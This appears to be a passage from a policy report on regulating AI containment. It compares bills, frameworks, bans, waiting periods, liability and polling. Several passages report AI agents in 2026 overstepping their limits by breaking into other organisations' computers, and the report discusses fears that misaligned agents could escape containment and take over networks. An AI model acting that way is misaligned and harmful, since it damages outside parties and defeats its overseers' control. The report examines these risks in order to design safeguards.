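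An isolated public facility is nearly what supporters of containment want, but the model would move there only after it had been trained and perhaps used internally for months. Public ownership doesn't guarantee containment either, since some of the agents that acted against outsiders in 2026 were running in a British government test.

The older and more radical proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis published in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. MAGIC would be a highly secure international institution and the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on such work everywhere else, while narrow AI models would remain legal. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis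 set aside whether governments would agree to this.

With only one developer, there would be no race, and inspectors would have one place to watch. But the whole world would depend on one set of barriers, and a single shared fault could defeat all of them. Any country that stayed out of the arrangement could also keep building under whatever conditions it liked.

### The stage at which each measure binds

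The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Does it bind during training and internal testing, or only at release? | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Partly: the company must follow its own plan and report on risks from internal use | Nobody; fines only |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Partly: security for weights during development; outside evaluation before release | European Commission, for models on the market |
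| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; starts January 2027 | Partly, much like SB 53 | Much like SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Yearly audit, not tied to a stage | No stopping power reported |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Neither; the review comes before release | Nobody under the order |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Neither; promises controls and auditors | Nobody under the accord |
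| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Mainly deployed models; shutdown follows an incident | Homeland Security |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced 2025 | Only at release: federal testing is a condition of deployment | Energy Department, through that condition |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026; since revised | Partly: emergency orders reach development and internal use, but no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Secretary |
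| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Mainly at release, through a licence | Commerce Department regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Before internal deployment; possible limits on development | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, under revision | Testing duties; a court order could block release or use | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Cantwell framework | Outline | Continuous testing, but the audit comes before release | Not specified |
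| National AI Charter Act | Framework | Only at release, after tests in isolated public facilities | Federal inspectors |
| November safety and security framework | Unsigned proposal | Yes: examiners review safeguards while companies build models | Not specified |
| MAGIC | 2023 proposal | Yes: all advanced work happens in one institution | The institution and its member states |

The 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would demand a lot from developers but bind them late. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and the Energy Department would test for dangers including loss of control, according to Biometric Update.

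Of the federal bills, the SAFE AI Act would apply earliest in a model's life, because its evaluators would test a model before the company itself used it. But a developer could finish training a model with tools before that test, unless CAISI used its power over development to impose conditions earlier. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the president signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

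Amodei's November outline would require a risk assessment before training begins, earlier than most of the bills would. A company could make that assessment and then train the model on a badly sealed network, so the outline would still need a standard for the network. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have displaced state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, such as SB 53. Politico reports that the revised version would override only weaker state laws, and Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three newest federal bills would override stronger ones. California could therefore write its own containment standard without waiting for Congress.

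## Arguments for and against regulating early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. At first, people can change a technology cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. People had built cities around driving before officials understood smog and traffic jams.

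Containment poses the same problem. In 2026 only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could still change how all of them run their tests, but nobody knows which barriers will matter most for the models of 2030. If governments wait to find out, developers may already have built their research around AI systems with wide access to company networks, and isolating those systems would mean redesigning the work. Late control might be impossible for AI, not just expensive as it was for cars, because nobody can recall an escaped copy.

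A government can also act too early. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his company, Anthropic, had mostly asked for transparency rules because the risks were too unclear for anything more precise. In June 2026, it began calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models. It is reasonable to ask for stricter rules as the risks become clearer, but a developer could put off regulation every year by arguing that they are still too unclear.

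Collingridge advised policymakers to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. This favours a containment rule with a review date over a permanent one. It also favours sealed tests over open ones, since a developer can open a sealed environment later but may not be able to take back a model that has escaped.

### The case for acting now

The main reason to act before the evidence is complete is that some escapes could not be reversed. Suppose officials don't know whether the yearly chance of a catastrophic escape is 1 per cent or zero, but could find out with a year of study. As in the earlier examples, the loss would be $10 trillion, and a rule that halves the risk would cost $5 billion a year. Waiting a year saves $5 billion if the chance is zero and loses $45 billion on average if it is 1 per cent. Waiting is therefore better only if officials think the higher figure is less than 10 per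 cent likely to be correct.

However, this assumes that legislators would repeal an unnecessary rule after a year. If the rule stayed in force for ten years, its cost in the safe case would be $50 billion, and acting now would be worthwhile only if the dangerous case was more than 53 per cent likely. An early rule is much easier to defend if it expires unless legislators renew it.

Laws also take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. On the timetable given earlier, the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would put off most of its duties until September 2028. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that happened, it would come at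 least a year before most of the duties took effect. Even if it happened a year later than he feared, most of the duties would start no earlier than the takeover.

Congress has moved slowly so far. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of a broad AI package in June 2026. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". In the Senate, bipartisan safety talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress can't rush AI legislation, WLRN reported.

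Wiblin suggests reconciling speed with care by writing good bills now and keeping them ready for the next shocking incident. He expects political willingness to act to grow tenfold or a hundredfold after such an incident, but he also expects the typical legislator involved to know less and the public to be angrier. A bill that experts had already debated for a year would be less likely than one written after the incident to punish companies without containing anything. The plan doesn't help if the incident itself is irreversible.

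One argument for regulating early is that some facilities take years to build. The United States government chose a Kansas site for its newest high-containment animal-disease laboratory in 2009 and opened the laboratory in 2023. A government centre for isolated AI tests would probably take less time, but it would still need a building, chips, power and staff with security clearance. The argument is weaker for changes to existing networks, since Britain's AI Security Institute took about two months to tighten its own test environment after its agents misbehaved.

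Finally, a rule that applies to every developer removes the disadvantage of slowing down first. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article from Freedom Bunker. The advocacy groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September argue that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI), and they want the government to set binding standards. A national law can bind only companies within its jurisdiction, though, so the argument is less persuasive if foreign developers are close behind.

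### A rule without a definition

Sam Raus, a fellow at the commentary organisation Young Voices, objects in a Townhall column that there is no technical, scientific or legal definition for determining when a model has become superintelligent. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor go further in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The Sanders–Casar bill illustrates the difficulty. According to MeriTalk, its definition includes any system that somebody could easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor might argue that some models already on sale fit that description, even if a company's lawyers would deny that any model ever could.

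A containment rule can avoid the word "superintelligence". Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill applies to any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, which a company can calculate from its own records. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI. They expect models trained with the same computing power to keep getting more capable as methods improve. Anthropic's June framework therefore calls for reviewing its thresholds at least once a year and eventually replacing them with measures of capability. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, only Congress could approve a new definition, so the threshold could stay in force long after it stopped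 being useful.

Recursive self-improvement is also hard to define. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a company would break a ban by using a coding agent to improve its training software, or letting the agent run experiments and pick the best results. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation and considers an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely, finds security rules for training the least controversial proposal. An inspector can check whether a test computer has a route to the internet without deciding whether the model on it is superintelligent.

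### Protecting against the wrong thing

Narayanan and Kapoor believe AI will affect society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. If so, they argue, drastic policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things "much worse". They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, so that it can absorb any harm. Their argument is better than the objection about definitions because it would hold even if lawyers agreed on a perfect definition.

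This objection applies mostly to bans, however. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves would isolate AI systems from the open internet as one layer of defence, and a sealed test network would have been useful in 2026 whether or not superintelligence is possible. A containment rule risks being too specific. If Congress required developers to cut internet access during tests, a company could comply fully and still miss the next serious failure, which might come from a model that gave its developers bad advice in the answers they were supposed to read.

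A law can reduce this risk by setting the required result and letting an agency update the methods. But that gives the agency more discretion, which other critics fear.

### Incumbents and officials

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, says rules aimed at companies with "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and keep others out. Size thresholds partly address this objection, since the financial test in Anthropic's framework would exempt most start-ups. The problem is greatest for a company just above the threshold. If containment and security cost $500 million a year, as in an earlier example, a developer with a $1 billion research budget would need another $500 million. Shared test facilities that smaller developers could rent would reduce this cost without lowering the standard.

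Inconsistent rules add to the expense. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls for one federal law that overrides state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The groups in the ARI letter want a federal minimum that states may exceed, since they fear Congress would trade strong state laws for a weak national one. A company could comply if all 50 states accepted the same inspection of a single sealed network, but it would be much harder if each state required a different design.

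Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He calls the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. This is somewhat unfair, because Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, in a passage Lifland quotes. But his fear has a recent basis in the forced suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, four months after the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon, according to CNA.

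The June suspension is also an argument for a statute, which could require written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a role for federal courts, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Lifland accepts that officials would make contested judgements, because no one can assess these risks well, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

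The risk of abuse also depends on what the official has to decide. Deciding that a model is "too dangerous" is a broad judgement that could hide a political motive. An outside engineer can check a narrower finding, such as an open connection in a test network, and the company can end the halt by closing the connection. A power limited to containment faults would be harder to misuse, but it would not stop a dangerous model in a well-built environment.

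### Competition with China

Raus expects that China would ignore an American ban and that companies such as DeepSeek would keep advancing while the United States held itself back. His opponents offer better evidence for this than he does. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

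A containment rule uses up much less of that lead than a pause does. Six weeks of delay would use up 23 per cent of a six-month lead, or 12 per cent of a one-year lead. Routine checks that took 2 per cent of a cluster's time would delay work by about one week a year, or 4 per cent of a six-month lead. Good security may even preserve the lead, because a rival that steals a model's weights immediately catches up with that model. So fear of China, though a strong argument against a long pause by one country, is a weak argument against well-designed test environments.

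The argument that regulation depends on China's cooperation becomes stronger as the rule becomes stricter. If the top hazard level permitted no work at all, a containment rule would become a pause for the most capable models, and the United States would need China to accept something similar. China also has reason to keep agents from escaping, since a rogue agent could damage Chinese networks. MeriTalk reports that Senator Cantwell has proposed a secure line to China for serious AI incidents, modelled on the Cold War "red phone". In September the White House took steps toward an incident hotline with China. A hotline would help after an escape, but it would not show either government how the other tests its models.

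### Lost research and existing law

Isolation can slow safety research. Lorica points out that researchers need realistic environments to test dangerous abilities, especially in cybersecurity, although he doesn't think this justifies unrestricted access to outside systems. A developer can copy websites and company networks inside the sealed environment, but that takes work. Outside researchers could lose more than companies, because a university would find it harder to pay for an approved facility. A regulator could exempt low-risk studies or give researchers time at a public facility.

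Delaying AI also harms people it would have helped. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is right, even a one-week delay would do serious harm. But most containment rules would not affect medical tools already released and would slow only the testing of new frontier models.

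Some critics think no new rule is necessary. Raus would enforce current law when an AI system commits fraud or hacks a network, and President Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, according to Reuters. But the main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to enter Hugging Face. Prosecutors could struggle to find a person with the required intent. Victims can still sue for negligence, which requires carelessness rather than intent, but only after the harm has occurred.

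### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025, researchers and public figures issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Des Browne, a former British defence secretary. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Browne compares developing superintelligence with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some physicists feared that the test might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne says leading AI scientists have reached no such reassuring result and see no technical means of controlling a system more intelligent than people.

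The case for a ban rests on the burden of proof, not on a calculation showing that disaster is likely, which nobody has. Browne and the other signatories would make the developer show that superintelligence is safe before building it, and they don't think a locked environment is an acceptable substitute for that proof.

The Sanders–Casar bill would create a permanent ban under American law. MeriTalk reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty" that forces them to dissolve.

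The MIRI draft would apply to the whole world. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with three classes of training:

| Computing operations used in training | What the agreement would allow |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Training without approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Training with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | No new training |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU AI Act, so the agreement would prohibit even new models well below the 2026 frontier, but people could keep using existing safe applications. To check compliance, the coalition would locate AI chips, track new ones and put any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into better training methods. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* explains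 that counting chips would no longer work if people could train powerful AI on home computers.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian power. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist yet.

If no barrier can hold a superintelligence, a ban would do more than containment, because a rule that lets companies build one in a sealed facility only postpones the disaster. But a ban on superintelligence alone would not have applied to the agents of 2026, which were not superintelligent but still broke into other organisations' computers. Even supporters of a ban therefore have a reason to want containment rules for the models it would leave legal. A ban can also fail if somebody evades it in secret. Scher and colleagues expect that if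 the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with the frontier in a couple of years.

### Slowing the frontier

Pacing means slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed doing this through outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries and their developers, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His November essay added a 60- to 90-day wait, which an agency could extend, before a new model may help build its successor.

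The wait costs less time than it seems to, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research *k* times as fast and the wait lasts *w* days, the developer loses

w × (1 − 1/k)

days of work at the new speed. Take a wait of 75 days. A model that speeds up research by 20 per cent costs the developer 12.5 days, one that doubles the speed costs 37.5 days, and one that makes research ten times as fast costs 67.5 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when a new model would accelerate research most. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

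Using a more detailed forecasting model, Lifland estimated that applying the 60- to 90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He says both estimates are highly uncertain. He supports the wait but wants a longer one, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

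Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI also finds the waiting period "too fast", according to Common Dreams. Westover and Sheffield, the AI Futures researchers, object to the part of Amodei's plan that lets officials approve or block models one at a time. They fear "safety-washing", in which companies continue to act dangerously with official approval. This criticism also applies to containment, because a company might present an inspector's certificate that a test network is sound as evidence that the model is safe.

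Pacing and containment depend on each other, because a sealed environment is of little use if staff have only two days to test a model, and a 90-day wait is dangerous if the model is on an open network during that time. Both are difficult to enforce. Tech Trenches points out that during Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company itself decides what counts as exempt safety work and what counts as work on capabilities. A legal waiting period would need inspectors who could examine individual research projects.

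### Leaving it to the courts

In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, former White House adviser Dean Ball proposes relying on existing common law, the rules judges develop case by case, to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. He would also require large developers to disclose information. His plan would not regulate development, and it would stop states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. He presents this as a period for learning what AI is before deciding what to do about it.

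Relying on courts answers Collingridge directly, because courts don't have to predict the harm. They wait until it happens and then ask whether the company took reasonable care. A judge who had heard about ten misconfigured test environments would know more about them than a legislator writing a law before the first. Court action may be enough for harms that money can repair, such as a company's lost business after a break-in.

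Liability works less well for containment. The harms in 2026 were small compared with the cost of preventing a much larger one. If a break-in leads to $10 million in damages and there is a 50 per cent chance that it is traced to the developer, the developer expects to pay $5 million. In the earlier example, six weeks of extra work on a $50 billion cluster costs at least $230 million. The prospect of such lawsuits would therefore not justify the cost of the delay, and after a catastrophe the company could not cover the damage.

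Insurance might help, because an insurer could demand good containment before selling a policy. But Lorica doubts that insurers can price a risk with so little historical data, and points out that courts may struggle to separate harm caused by a faulty model from harm caused by the mistakes of the company that deployed it. Testing in a developer's own building avoids the second problem, because the same company usually controls both the model and the environment.

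Liability can also support other rules. According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with safety regulations, so that a careless company could not use an inspector's approval as a defence. A written containment standard would also help victims, who could point to a specific precaution the developer skipped.

### What people tell pollsters

The public is more sympathetic to regulation than Congress has been. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He also says 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, but he does not give the question wording or sample for either result.

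The first result matches a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025. Gallup asked whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Because the question combined safety with data security, people worried about extinction and people worried only about stolen credit-card numbers would have given the same answer.

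In a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute, which organised the superintelligence statement, campaigns for such limits. The sampling error is about two percentage points. The 64 per cent combines people who want proof of safety and control first with people who want a permanent ban. A containment rule might satisfy some of the first group but none of the second. Neither survey included questions about sealed test environments or information about their cost.

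Popular support may not be enough to pass a law. Wiblin puts the Democrats in the new Congress at 56 of 100 senators and at least 250 of 435 House members. Even if all of them voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican House members.

### Facts and values

Evidence could settle several of these disputes, at least in principle:

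| Question of fact | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophic escape? | Incident records and tests of more capable models in sealed environments |
| How much does isolation slow research? | The same experiments inside and outside a sealed environment |
| Do compliance costs keep out challengers? | New companies' budgets before and after a rule |
| Would China match an American limit? | Negotiations, and inspections that both sides accept |
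| How much time does a waiting period gain? | Research speed at companies that adopt one |

Some of the evidence needed to judge a rule will come only from trying it, and the most important figure, the chance of catastrophe, may stay uncertain until it is too late to prevent one. Expert opinion is a poor substitute because researchers disagree. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

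Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and few people would disagree. If the chance were one in a thousand, one person might still refuse the risk on behalf of future generations, while another with a sick child might accept it in the hope of a cure. People also disagree about whether developers should have to prove that their work is safe or governments that it is dangerous. Those who fear officials more than companies will accept a higher risk of an AI escaping to keep the state from having the power to shut AI work down.

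Competition with China raises the factual question of how far ahead American companies are. It also raises the question of whether an authoritarian government with powerful AI would be worse than a higher chance of losing control of AI altogether, which is partly a judgement about what makes a future worth having.

The October 2025 statement requires public support as well as safety, and no engineer could meet the first condition. If most people did not want to share the world with a superintelligence, even a perfect containment facility would not resolve their objection.
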